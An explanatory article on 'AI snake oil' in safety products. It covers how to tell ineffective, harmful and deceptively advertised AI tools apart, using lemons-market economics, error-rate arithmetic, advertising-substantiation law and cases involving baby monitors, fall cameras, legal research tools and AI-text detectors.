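# Snake-oil claims about AI safety and protection tools: how to tell an ineffective product from a harmful one

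## What "snake oil" means, and the three questions to keep apart

AI snake oil is artificial intelligence that "does not and cannot work as advertised". Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the term that meaning in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, quoted in Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. The original snake oil was a patent medicine. In an interview also titled *AI Snake Oil*, Hendrix (2024) recounts how Clark Stanley cut open a live snake before a crowd in Chicago in 1893, boiled it, skimmed off the fat and offered bottles of it as a cure-all. In 1917 federal investigators found that his product contained mineral oil, what seemed to be beef fat, red pepper and turpentine, and his only penalty was a fine.

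Many AI products now come with a promise of protection. Some are meant to protect against AI, such as text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote an essay, and cloaking tools, which alter an image slightly so that AI models misread it or learn the wrong thing from it. Others are ordinary safety products that use AI, such as cameras that look for guns, sensors that raise an alarm when an old person falls, and baby monitors. A third group concerns the safety of AI systems themselves, and ranges from filters that block dangerous requests to a developer's statement that its model poses little risk. Any of these can fail to work, hurt somebody, or be sold on a false claim. These are separate faults, but people who call a product snake oil often mean all of them at once.

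The term came out of hiring. In the first chapter of *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe how a former researcher at a company that sold hiring automation contacted Narayanan in late 2019. The researcher said that people at the company knew the tool was not very effective and that the company had suppressed internal efforts to investigate its accuracy. (In NDTV's *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Kapoor instead describes a confidential call from an employee.) Products of this kind scored applicants' personality and fit from a 30-second video, in which they might talk about something as irrelevant as a hobby. Narayanan included these products in an upcoming talk at MIT. In the slides, *How to recognize AI snake oil*, he called one of them "essentially an elaborate random number generator".

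He had no test results when he wrote that, but a journalist later produced some by uploading copies of the same video with small changes. Adding a bookshelf to the background changed the score radically, and so did adding a pair of glasses, according to The Singju Post's transcript of a talk Narayanan gave in 2025.

The definition makes two claims, that a product does not work and that it *cannot* work, and they need different evidence. Testing can settle the first. The second requires a reason why a better version would fail too, and for Narayanan and Kapoor that reason is usually missing information. On WBUR's *The big promises — and hidden challenges — of AI* (2024), Narayanan contrasted hiring software with a model that identified houses in Flint, Michigan, that were likely to have lead pipes. The model did well because the pipes had been in the ground for fifty years, so the answer existed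 even though the records had gone missing. Hiring software tries to predict how an applicant will do in a job, which depends partly on a workplace the applicant has not yet entered.

The 2019 slides describe a competition in which 457 researchers tried to predict how children's lives would turn out, using some 13,000 facts about each family. The best models hardly beat a linear formula with four variables. The slides also report that COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, used 137 features and was right 65% of the time. A formula with only two features, age and number of prior offences, was about as accurate, at 67%.

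This is strong evidence about life outcomes, but it does not carry over to most safety products. An object in a schoolbag either is a gun or isn't, and every essay already has an author, though the text may not hold a usable trace of that author. Narayanan counts cheating detectors as snake oil "at least as of today", and in Princeton Engineering's *AI Snake Oil* he softens "cannot" to "probably can't". For a gun camera or a fall monitor, it is more useful to make the weaker claim that the product is ineffective, meaning that it does not deliver the stated benefit under the buyer's conditions of use. A test can support that claim without a theory of what AI can never do.

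### Does it work, is anyone worse off, were buyers misled?

In *How to spot real value in AI — and avoid the snake oil*, Murray reports that Narayanan advises buyers to ask whether a tool works as claimed and whether it could cause harm even if it does. The first question combines whether the tool works with whether the vendor describes it accurately. It helps to ask these separately, because the vendor of a failing fall detector can make it work as claimed by lowering the claim, which does nothing for the person whose fall goes undetected.

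A product is harmful if it leaves users or third parties worse off than they would be without it, beyond the price they paid. A claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable buyer about something that matters to the purchase, whether or not the seller meant to mislead, though intent matters for fraud. Neither definition depends on whether the product works, and all eight combinations of effective or not, harmful or not, and deceptive or not are possible.

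| Does it work? | Is anyone worse off? | Were buyers misled? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | No | The Flint model for finding lead pipes |
| Yes | No | Yes | A calendar assistant sold as AI, with people answering the emails |
| Yes | Yes | No | Face recognition that kept lawyers out of Madison Square Garden |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A baby monitor that works, from a maker who sells the recordings after promising to keep them private (invented case) |
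| No | No | No | Glaze, a free cloaking tool with openly stated limits, against a copier who can undo the cloak, for an artist who would have posted the pictures anyway |
| No | No | Yes | Secustick, a "secure" USB stick without encryption, for an owner who would otherwise have carried an ordinary one |
| No | Yes | No | Idaho's formula for disability allowances, which the state built for itself |
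| No | Yes | Yes | ScaleFactor, "AI" bookkeeping that left customers with books full of errors |

The Madison Square Garden case in *AI Snake Oil* is a clear example of a product that works and still causes harm. The venue's owner banned all lawyers at firms that were suing it and used face recognition at the door to enforce the ban. In 2022 it turned away a lawyer who had come to hear Mariah Carey on a birthday ticket that cost nearly $400. The product did what its buyer wanted but harmed someone else, which is common with surveillance products.

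Harm is always relative to what the user would have done without the product, and Glaze and Secustick are in their current rows only because of that comparison. An artist who posts more work because the cloak feels like protection, or a traveller who puts client files on the stick because the box is labelled "secure", belongs in a different row. Even the hiring software, the original example of AI snake oil, is hard to place. Narayanan conceded on WBUR that if a firm replaces a biased recruiter with something completely arbitrary, "maybe that's better", but he said firms should be honest about having done it.

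*AI Scams Are the Point*, a review in The New Republic, objects that the book spends too long on whether AI works and too little on who controls it and to what ends, since police forces and border authorities may want such a system "regardless of whether it works or not". The objection has some merit. Narayanan told Hendrix that an arbitrary hiring tool gives a swamped personnel department "some excuse" for having cut the pile to ten candidates. A buyer who wanted an excuse has not been misled and may not be swayed by proof that the tool fails, but everyone else should be. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) argues for asking early whether a product works, because one that doesn't has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks, and this holds whoever controls the product.

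### Why buyers cannot easily tell

Even when many products fail, buyers may not notice and go elsewhere. The economist George Akerlof explained why in a 1970 paper on the used-car market, where the seller knows whether a car is a "lemon" and the buyer doesn't.

Suppose three makers offer equal numbers of fall monitors that look alike. The monitors are worth $100, $200 and $300 to a family and cost $80, $180 and $280 to make. A family that cannot tell them apart will pay the average value, $200. The best maker would lose $80 on every sale, so it leaves. The average value of the remaining monitors is $150, so the middle maker leaves too. Now only the worst monitor is on sale, at $100, although families would have paid $300 for the best one, which cost $280 to make.

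In Akerlof's example, the market disappears. Car quality is spread evenly from zero to some maximum, and each car is worth 1.5 times as much to a buyer as to its owner. At any price *p*, only owners who value their car at less than *p* will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and 3*p*/4 to a buyer, so no buyer will pay *p*. According to a World Economic Forum (2015) explainer of the paper, buying a lemon is a milder outcome than this because a trade still takes place.

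Schneier (2007), in *A Security Market for Lemons*, applied this to computer security. His example was a USB stick called Secustick. Its makers said that it erased its contents after too many wrong passwords and that French intelligence had approved it. The website Tweakers.net took it apart and found no self-destruct feature, a password that was easy to bypass and unencrypted data. Schneier admitted that even he, a security expert, could not tell a rival's encrypted stick from Secustick, since the makers named the same algorithms and made the same claims. Real security costs more and takes longer to develop, so the bad stick reaches the shop first and at a lower price. He recalled that of the hundred or so firewalls that once competed, the ones that were easy to set up won.

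Buyers need a signal that a good maker can send and a bad one can't. Warranties, independent testers, technical standards and reputation can all serve, but they can also mislead, because reviewers tend to measure what is easy to measure, such as a firewall's speed. According to *AI Snake Oil*, the hiring-software vendors Pymetrics and HireVue each brought in outside auditors but let them examine only whether the software was biased by race or gender. Because the audits didn't cover whether the software worked, a random number generator would easily pass them.

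Many safety products are also hard to judge after purchase, unlike a used car, whose defects often show up when it is driven. Economists call a product a credence good if buyers cannot verify its quality even after using it, and many safety products come close to this. A school that buys a gun-detection camera and sees no gun in ten years learns how often the camera raises false alarms, but not whether it would detect a gun. If a student denies using AI after a text detector flags their work, the teacher may never find out whether the detector was right. A family can find out whether its fall monitor works, but only when somebody falls.

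Snake-oil sellers who know their product doesn't work and those who don't know are probably both common. *The Market for Silver Bullets* (Grigg, 2008) argues that neither buyers nor sellers of security have enough information to decide rationally, so the "lemons" model, in which the seller knows the quality and the buyer doesn't, is wrong for this market. In Financial Cryptography's *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), Grigg cited a survey in which nearly every company rated its security controls as equally effective, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely. He granted that this didn't settle the matter, and it couldn't show what sellers know, because the people surveyed were buyers. The hiring whistleblower is evidence of a seller who knew. Narayanan and Kapoor write that commercial AI snake oil "usually" comes from companies that know their product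 doesn't work, but they give no count. The remedy depends on the kind of seller, because a warranty or a disclosure rule can reveal what a seller knows, but someone has to pay for a test if nobody knows whether the product works.

### How AI products fail

Raji and colleagues could not find a good definition of a working product. "Fit for its intended use" doesn't work when the intended use is impossible. "Lives up to the vendor's claims" lets the vendor set an easy target, and "meets stakeholders' expectations" would count any complaint as a failure. So they grouped failures by cause instead, using 283 cases between 2012 and 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. The cases came from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies, crowdsourced from journalism professionals. The collection shows how AI products fail, but it is a poor guide to how often, because it includes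 only cases that somebody noticed and reported.

Some products attempt impossible tasks. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that would infer criminality from a face, "with no racial bias". Nothing in a face indicates criminality, so no version of the software could work. Other tasks are impossible only in practice. Predictive policing needs an accurate record of where and when crimes happen, but the available records cover only what victims reported and where police were looking. Products in this group most closely match the "cannot" in the definition of snake oil, and the only sensible response is to stop attempting these tasks.

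In an engineering failure, the task is feasible but the developers get it wrong. Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities. Some saw their allowances drop suddenly, and the state told them that the calculation was a trade secret. When a court forced disclosure, it turned out that the state had thrown out two-thirds of its records because of errors and built the formula on the rest. A missing safety feature is also an engineering failure. In 2014 Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that owners could silence with a wave of the hand, because the company's tests had shown that they could do so by accident. No sensor recognises a wave perfectly, so the mistake was to let one switch off the alarm without a backup.

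Some systems fail only after deployment, because conditions change, an opponent tries to beat them, or customers use them in ways the designers did not plan for. People have fooled face recognition with 3D-printed masks, and the Las Vegas police ran almost half of one year's face-recognition searches on images considered "non-suitable" for the system. A sound product can fail under a buyer's conditions of use, so the definition of an ineffective product should include those conditions.

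The last group is failures of communication. ScaleFactor told small businesses that its AI could replace their accountants, while dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Some customers had to hire their own accountants back. The American Civil Liberties Union used Rekognition, Amazon's face-recognition service, to compare photographs of members of Congress with police mugshots, and got 28 false matches. Amazon answered that police should set the confidence threshold at 95% or 99%. The union had used the default, and Amazon's own blog posts and sales campaigns had put the threshold at 80% or 85%, while the advice to raise it was in manuals that customers did not read.

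The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reuses the scheme for general-purpose AI. Newer products also seem to fail in familiar ways. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (2026) sorted 125 failures caused by "skills", add-on packages of guidance for AI agents. In 86 cases, the fault lay in how the skill carried out its task, and in only two should the agent not have applied the skill at all. Most of these are engineering failures that can be fixed.

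### The basic error measures

One engineering failure in the collection shows why a single error figure is not enough. In 2015 the Educational Testing Service, which ran English exams in Britain, used voice recognition to find candidates who had sent someone else to sit the test. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the Home Office, which had no expertise to check the results, began cancelling visas. Experts later put the error rate anywhere from 1% to 30%, but the number of false accusations depends on what that rate is a share of. Taken as a share of the roughly 33,900 "invalid" tests, it means between about 340 and 10,200 false accusations, while a share of honest candidates would give a very different number.

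Four measures keep this straight. Take an invented text detector and 100 essays, ten of them by a language model.

| | Detector flags it | Detector passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrote it | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Student wrote it | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The base rate is the share of examined cases that are real, here 10 of 100, or 10%. The miss rate is the share of real cases that the detector fails to flag, here 2 of 10, or 20%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, here 9 of 90, or 10%. Accuracy is the share of all cases that it classifies correctly, here 89 of 100 (8 real and 81 harmless), or 89%.

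The false positive rate is the share of honest students who are wrongly flagged, but people often misread it as the chance that an accusation is wrong. That chance is 9 in 17 here, more than half. Accuracy is even less informative, because it combines both kinds of correct answer and most of the essays were honest. A program that never flagged anything would miss every AI-written essay and still score 90%, one point better than the detector.

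## Write down the claim and the evidence it needs

Kami Vision, which makes AI systems for senior care and home security, advertised a camera that detects falls. *NAD Continues to Scrutinize AI Claims*, a note by the American law firm Kelley Drye, quotes the company's claim that the camera "ensures 99% accuracy, meaning no more false alerts" and a second claim that gives the figure as 99.5%.

Nobody could check either number as it stands. If accuracy is measured over every moment of the day, a camera that never raised an alert would be right more than 99% of the time, just as the program that never flagged an essay scored 90%. A camera that is 99% accurate can also send false alerts. If it judges 1,000 harmless movements a month that look a little like falls, such as an old man dropping into an armchair, and gets 1% of them wrong, his daughter will receive ten false alerts a month.

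A claim is testable if it includes the answers to five questions. The last column below gives example answers for a fall camera, with invented figures.

| Question | Kami's advertising | A version somebody could test |
|---|---|---|
| What does it detect or prevent? | "Falls" | A person who ends up on the floor and stays there for 30 seconds |
| For whom? | Not stated | People over 75 who live alone, including some who use a walking frame |
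| Under which conditions? | "24/7 monitoring" | In view of one camera, mounted as the manual describes, by day and by night |
| How often? | "99% accuracy" | An alert within a minute for at least 95 of 100 falls, and at most one false alert a month |
| Compared with what? | "Unmatched home safety" | An alarm button worn round the neck |

Claims about detecting falls and claims about preventing them should be written as separate sentences. Kami also advertised that the camera could show caregivers why someone fell and so help to prevent future falls. Supporting that claim would take a comparison of how often people fall in homes with and without the camera, because even a good count of detected falls can't show that the camera helps to prevent them.

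Sellers often don't say which products they are comparing theirs with. Nanit, which makes a video baby monitor, called its product the "#1 baby monitor". The ads didn't limit the claim to video monitors, so the National Advertising Division (NAD), the US advertising industry's review body, included wearable products such as Owlet's Dream Sock in the comparison and recommended that Nanit drop the claim, according to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Recommends Nanit Discontinue “#1 Baby Monitor” Claims*.

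### Express claims, implied claims and puffery

An express claim is one that the seller states outright, such as "99% accuracy". An implied claim is one that a reasonable person would take from the ad as a whole. In June 2026, the UK's Advertising Standards Authority ruled on an implied claim in an ad for a phone app named "Blood Pressure". The ad showed a finger on a phone's fingerprint display with readings of 132 and 75, but never stated that the app could measure anything (ASA, 2026). The regulator held that the name and the picture implied that it could, and the developer offered no evidence that it did. The case didn't concern AI, but a picture of a sleeping baby beside a green tick would also imply a claim.

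The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces US law against deceptive advertising. It teaches in its training slides that an ad can have more than one reasonable meaning, and that the seller is liable if any of them is false. A buyer should therefore write down the implied claims as well as the stated ones, and ask the seller which of them it stands behind.

Puffery is praise too vague to test. The British advertising code, published by the ASA, allows obvious exaggeration that the average consumer is unlikely to take literally, provided it doesn't mislead. The ASA's *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads* gives the example of a car insurer that advertised cover that "really solves your problems". By contrast, the maker of a diet app that claims to work out a meal's nutrients from a photograph would need evidence that the app is accurate.

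The most common phrase, "AI-powered", is also the hardest to classify. About 70% of the AI claims examined for ASA's *AI as a Marketing Term Report* were general ones like this, and 30% described something specific that the AI did. "AI-powered" is a factual claim, not puffery, because a product either uses AI or doesn't. But a seller can prove it by pointing to a chip, which doesn't show whether the product works.

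### A reasonable basis, held before the claim

In a policy statement, the FTC (1984) reaffirmed the American rule that anyone who makes an objective claim about a product must have a reasonable basis for it before publishing. The FTC's reasoning is that such a claim implies the seller has grounds for it, and buyers would rely on it less if they knew the seller had none. A company that advertises a detection rate without having tested it has therefore broken the law even if the rate turns out to be right.

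Grigg objected to the "lemons" model because sellers of security often don't know the quality of what they sell. This rule covers those sellers too, because the FTC only has to show that a company had no adequate basis for calling its product good, whether or not the company knew it was bad.

A seller that mentions its evidence in an ad must have at least that much. If the ad says "tests prove" a claim, the seller must have tests that prove it. The same rule applies to implied claims, if that reading of the ad is reasonable. Tests done after the ad appeared don't cure the violation, but the FTC may consider them when deciding whether to bring a case, how good the earlier evidence was, and how broad an order to seek.

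The amount of evidence needed for a reasonable basis depends on six factors, known as the Pfizer factors after a 1972 case. Pfizer had advertised that a product would anaesthetise the nerves in sunburned skin. The FTC decided that the company needed support for this claim before making it, according to the law firm Davis+Gilbert. The table applies the factors to two invented products, one for safety and one for convenience.

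| Factor | Why it matters | Fall camera: "detects 99% of falls" | Photo app: "finds every picture of your dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of claim | Buyers lean more on a precise claim, or one they can't check | A precise figure about safety, which a family can't check | The owner can check it in an evening |
| Type of product | People depend on some products more than others | A family may visit less because of it | Nobody depends on it |
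| Consequences of a false claim | The worse the result, the stronger the evidence should be | Someone lies on the floor overnight | Some pictures stay hidden |
| Benefits of a true claim | Too strict a demand would keep useful facts from buyers | Help arrives sooner | A little time saved |
| Cost of testing | An impossible test would silence honest sellers | High, because real falls are rare | Low, because labelled pictures are plentiful |
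| What experts expect | Specialists know which tests can be trusted | Probably a trial in real homes | A test on pictures the app has not seen |

A few hundred labelled pictures would be enough for the photo app. For the camera, the consequences are a reason to require strong evidence, but the cost of testing and the value of a true claim are reasons to accept weaker evidence.

The size of the trial needed is easy to estimate. Suppose the seller records real falls and the camera catches every one. If its true detection rate were 99%, the chance of catching 300 in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and a worse camera would have an even smaller chance. So about 300 falls without a miss would be decent evidence for "at least 99%". If the people in the trial fall once every two years on average, the seller needs to follow 600 of them for a year. A claim of "at least 95%" needs only about 60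 falls, and so 120 people, which means a seller that can't afford the larger trial can usually still test a weaker claim.

For safety claims, the FTC has largely settled the conflict in favour of strong evidence. Its *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* requires competent and reliable evidence for an ordinary objective claim, but scientific evidence for a claim about a product's safety features. Qualified people must have produced that scientific evidence objectively, using methods their profession accepts as accurate. For a claim to treat a serious disease, the notice requires a randomised, controlled trial on people. A company that sells a fall camera therefore can't excuse relying on a testimonial by saying that falls are rare and it could get nothing better.

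### The same claim in other countries

If the camera's maker had tested it only in a studio, with young actors falling onto mats, its claim would probably fail in Canada. Sellers there must base any performance claim on an "adequate and proper test" done before they make the claim. The Competition Bureau explains that the test must reflect how people use the product in the real world and support the general impression of the ad. It gives the example of a heat pump tested only in Southern Ontario, where winters are mild, but advertised to the whole country. The Bureau also warns sellers not to rely on manuals, anecdotes or studies of similar products. It doesn't list the cost of testing as a consideration, though the Pfizer factors do include it. A company can face a penalty of $10 million for a first violation, or more if it gained enough from the deception.

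The gap between how a product is tested and how it is used is familiar in AI. It was central to the FTC's 2025 case against Workado, which sold an AI-text detector.

British advertisers must hold documentary evidence for their claims before they publish, and they mustn't leave out significant limitations. The ASA may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. It has already ruled against an ad for an AI product that made medical claims without authorisation and discouraged essential treatment. Many AI sellers build on somebody else's model, but under British guidance reported in SCL's *Committee on Advertising Practice issues guidance on using AI*, they can't blame a third-party developer when the product fails, or plead that they don't understand the technology or know how to test it.

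The European Union and Australia put more weight on what happens after an authority asks for evidence. Article 12 of the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 lets a court or authority require a trader to prove a factual claim, and treat the claim as inaccurate if the proof is missing or too weak. Under section 219 of the Australian Consumer Law, the regulator can send a seller a notice demanding material that could support a claim, normally within 21 days. The seller must answer, but a weak answer doesn't by itself prove that the claim was misleading. Australian law is stricter about claims about the future and presumes that the seller had no reasonable grounds for them unless there is evidence to the contrary.

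So a studio test would leave the maker legally exposed in all three jurisdictions. It is the wrong kind of test in Canada and may count as insufficient proof in the EU. In Australia, the regulator might still have to show that the camera does worse in people's homes.

### How reviewers judged three baby monitors and a fall camera

NAD is a self-regulatory body that applies rules much like the FTC's. It issues recommendations, which companies agree to follow but which don't bind the FTC. According to BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Annual Report 2025* (2026), NAD starts about a fifth of its cases itself, partly because consumers cannot evaluate some claims on their own. It holds AI claims to the same standard as other claims. In one 2025 case, a company advertised a productivity gain based on a study in which users *felt* more productive, and NAD recommended that it change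 the claim.

In Horizon Brands' own tests, its Tiny Traveler Ai Classic Baby Monitor detected laughing with about 89% accuracy and crying with about 78%, and its "Virtual Fence" alerts were about 90% accurate (BBB National Programs, 2025). NAD accepted that the product was "AI-powered", given evidence about its chip, but did not accept the emotion-detection claims as advertised. The camera had to be a certain distance from the baby, with the baby in the frame, and Horizon hadn't made these limits clear. Kelley Drye's *NAD Examines AI Claims* adds that NAD mentioned a "limited sample size" and seemed concerned that it hadn't seen the method behind the motion tests.

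NAD also objected to the claim that the monitor would "ensure" a baby's safety so that parents could "rest easy". "Rest easy" would be puffery in a mattress ad, but here a tired parent could take it to mean that they don't need to check on the baby.

Dorel fared much better in March 2026, when NAD found its claim about CryAssist supported. CryAssist is a feature in Dorel's bassinets that uses AI to sort a baby's cries into sleepy, fussy, gassy, agitated or hungry, which sounds less plausible than detecting a laugh. According to BBB National Programs' *Advertising Watchdogs Find Dorel’s AI-Related Claims Supported* (2026), Dorel supplied peer-reviewed research on the underlying model and evidence of how the technology performed in the devices. Kelley Drye, in an article on Mondaq, puts the accuracy at about 92%, in line with the 89–94% in existing research, and reports that it held up after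 Dorel built the model into its bassinets.

The two companies' best figures, about 92% and 90%, are too close to explain the different results. In its decision on Dorel, NAD named three things to examine: the data used to train the model, its performance on new data, and its performance in the product on sale. Dorel had evidence on all three, and it had also claimed less. In its ads, it told parents that a baby "might be" hungry, and it made no promise in that sentence about keeping the baby safe.

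Even so, NAD judged only whether Dorel could support what it had said, which did not include a comparison with parents. A parent who already guesses right nine times in ten would gain little from the feature. The 92% figure also presumably measures agreement with whoever labelled the recordings, since a baby can't confirm that it was gassy.

The second case against Nanit, brought by its competitor Owlet, covered almost the whole range of claims. The outcome appears in BBB National Programs' *National Advertising Division Finds Certain Smart Baby Monitor Challenged Messages Not Conveyed* (2026). NAD treated Nanit's phrase "smartest baby monitor", which could pass for puffery, as a claim to be better than rival monitors and found no adequate support for it. Under the British code, the ASA similarly reads an unqualified superlative as a comparison with every competing product.

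The most serious claim in the case was implied by social media posts that showed babies asleep on their stomachs, with text suggesting that Nanit relieved a mother's anxiety about it. NAD found that parents might conclude that the monitor could prevent the dangers of stomach sleeping, including sudden infant death syndrome. It also objected to the claim "Nanit alerts me if anything is wrong", because the device sends only certain kinds of alert.

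Nanit had also claimed that parents gained an extra "36 nights of sleep per year". At eight hours a night, that is about 47 more minutes of sleep every night, which a researcher could measure. But the evidence didn't adequately link babies' sleep to their parents' sleep. NAD did clear two claims about tracking a baby's "wellness", because in context they referred only to what the device offers. Nanit disagreed with parts of the decision but agreed to comply.

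Kami Vision never defended its 99% figure for detecting falls. According to BBB National Programs' *In National Advertising Division Inquiry, Kami Vision Voluntarily Discontinues Claims* (2026), the company permanently dropped the challenged claims during the inquiry, and NAD treated them as if it had recommended dropping them. Kelley Drye reports that Kami had also stopped marketing the product. NAD therefore never examined the claims, and nobody has shown that the camera missed more falls than Kami advertised. Someone who owns the camera should treat the figure as unsupported, which is reason enough not to rely on it.

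### "Hallucination-free" legal research

An absolute claim can be harder to test than it looks. One counterexample should refute it, but the seller can rescue it by narrowing a definition.

By 2024, lawyers had got into trouble for citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Vendors of legal databases offered tools that retrieve documents from the database and then have a language model write an answer from them, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Casetext said its product "does not make up facts", and a Thomson Reuters executive said the method cut hallucinations "to nearly zero".

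Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested this between March and May 2024. They wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them in advance so that they couldn't select the ones the tools got wrong. Some were ordinary research questions, some concerned recent or local law, some rested on a false premise, and the rest asked for simple facts. Legal experts graded the answers by hand, marking an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false or cited a source that didn't support it. They marked refusals and correct answers without sources as incomplete.

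| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, leaving out incomplete answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% | 46% |

The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows how much the hallucination rate depends on whether it is measured against all questions or only complete answers. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI hallucinated on the same share of questions, but Ask Practical Law AI gave so few complete answers that nearly half of them contained hallucinations.

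LexisNexis could still defend its wording. When somebody asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it described a real case by a different judge and cited it correctly. That answer is "hallucination-free" if the term means only that the link leads to an existing document. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool that linked to *Brown v. Board of Education* in response to every question would also meet that definition. LexisNexis later said that it had promised "not perfection" but hallucination-free linked citations. Few lawyers would have read the original slogan that way, and a real case that doesn't support the point is harder to spot than an invented one.

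Many of the test's questions were deliberately difficult, so the hallucination rates may be higher than in a typical day's work. The test also covered products from early 2024, and LexisNexis released a new version soon afterward. The vendors were right that their tools reduce hallucinations, since all three hallucinated less than GPT-4 working without a database.

Newer tests give mixed evidence. Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) put 200 research questions to three legal products and ChatGPT. The legal products were 78–81% accurate and ChatGPT 80%, and all four scored higher than lawyers working without AI. But Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication, and the market leaders were missing, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, so a buyer can't tell from the test how those products would have done.

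*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the two market leaders' tools for comparing the laws of all fifty states. The vendors had advertised "comprehensive reports" and work done "in minutes". The test used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about unemployment insurance, on which a program that always answered "yes" would score 50%. Westlaw's tool scored 58% and Lexis+ AI 64%. Half of Westlaw's "yes" answers were wrong, while Lexis+ AI missed 71% of the provisions it should have found.

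Those two scores warrant some caution. Some of the researchers had helped build a rival tool, STARA, which scored highest, at 83%. They then found that the answer key, compiled by government lawyers, had left out real laws, and correcting for this raised STARA's score to 92%. They didn't recheck the commercial tools in the same way, so those may deserve somewhat higher scores too.

No test has found a hallucination rate of zero. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight systems built for research and counted an answer as hallucinated if even one statement lacked support. The best system, which used GPT-5, hallucinated in 8% of its answers about one body of law and 20% about another. The models in these tests are at least about a year old, and current ones may well do better, but a vendor that wants to advertise its product as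 "hallucination-free" has to show that this is true of that product.

A research tool that beats an unaided lawyer may be well worth buying even if its label is false. A false label does harm by giving lawyers a reason not to check the tool's output. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) mentions a federal case from October 2026 in which the person who wrote the filings admitted using points from a Westlaw AI tool without checking them. The paper also cites a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, which had 2,203 entries, 1,264 of them from 2026. Those totals don't measure the error rate of legal products, since they grow with use and reporting, and Afane and colleagues note that most of the earlier incidents came from consumer chatbots.

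### A hallucination rate of one in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company whose AI drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 per 100,000. In September 2024 the Texas Attorney General announced that an investigation had found this and similar metrics "likely inaccurate", and that at least four major Texas hospitals were using the product. Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that the company also claimed a "critical hallucination rate" of less than 0.001%, which is the same rate as a percentage.

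The rate has no meaning until somebody defines "severe" and specifies whether the 100,000 are summaries, sentences or something else. Pieces had announced 5.4 million summaries. The advertised rate allows up to 54 severe errors among them if the unit is a summary, or up to 1,080 if the unit is a sentence and each summary has twenty.

To prove such a rate, Pieces would need about 300,000 summaries with no severe errors, by the same arithmetic as for the fall camera. A clinician who took two minutes to check each one against the patient's record would need 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. Software could do a first pass, but someone would then have to measure how many errors it misses.

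The case ended without a court deciding whether the figure was true. Pieces signed an agreement with the state, but told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and had stated its hallucination rate accurately. The company also clarified that the agreement was not a financial settlement, according to Healthcare Dive. The agreement lasts five years. It requires Pieces to either explain clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. The second option is much more useful to a hospital, because a clearly defined metric can still be inaccurate.

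## Check the accuracy figure against the conditions of use

An accuracy figure can be correct and clearly defined and still be wrong for a buyer whose use differs from the test. Workado, an Arizona company, sold a program that marked sentences that seemed to come from a language model. It advertised 98.3% accuracy and said it had trained the program on blog posts, Wikipedia entries and essays.

The FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, a complaint issued in August 2025, traces the figure to an undergraduate thesis. Students in Norway had built a model to detect machine-written academic text and put it online for anyone to use. They trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado did no further training and never tested the model on the marketing copy its customers submitted. The 98.3% came from the students' test on academic text. The students had also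 published results for other kinds of writing, where their best accuracy was 74.5% and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI-written texts.

The FTC confused these last two numbers in its press release. It gave 53% as the program's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content and quoted an official who said that the product "did no better than a coin toss". But 53.2% is the detection rate, the share of AI-written texts that the program catches, and doesn't measure how often the program wrongly flags human writing. If both of the students' figures come from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the program correctly passed about 95.8% of the human texts, since 53.2% and 95.8% average 74.5%, and wrongly flagged only about 4%. That would make it a poor detector but still much better than a coin, which would wrongly flag half of the human texts.

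On the same assumption, Workado could have raised the 74.5% to about 91.5% without improving the model, by testing it on a set of texts in which only one in ten was AI-written. Workado settled, so the FTC never had to prove its allegations, but the mismatch is easy to check against the students' published results. Workado also presented false positives as a strength on one of its web pages: "it's so good, it will even flag human-written text as AI".

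### What a flag means depends on the base rate

A teacher looking at a flagged essay wants to know how likely the flag is to be right. This is the positive predictive value, the share of a detector's flags that are correct. It depends on the detector's two error rates and on the base rate. With base rate *b*, miss rate *m* and false positive rate *f*:

positive predictive value = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

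The numerator is the share of all essays that are AI-written and flagged. The denominator is that share plus the share of all essays that are human-written but flagged. Suppose a college checks 10,000 essays with a detector that misses 30% of AI-written ones.

| False positive rate | AI-written essays | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 (10%) | 700 | 90 | 89% |
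| 1% | 100 (1%) | 70 | 99 | 41% |
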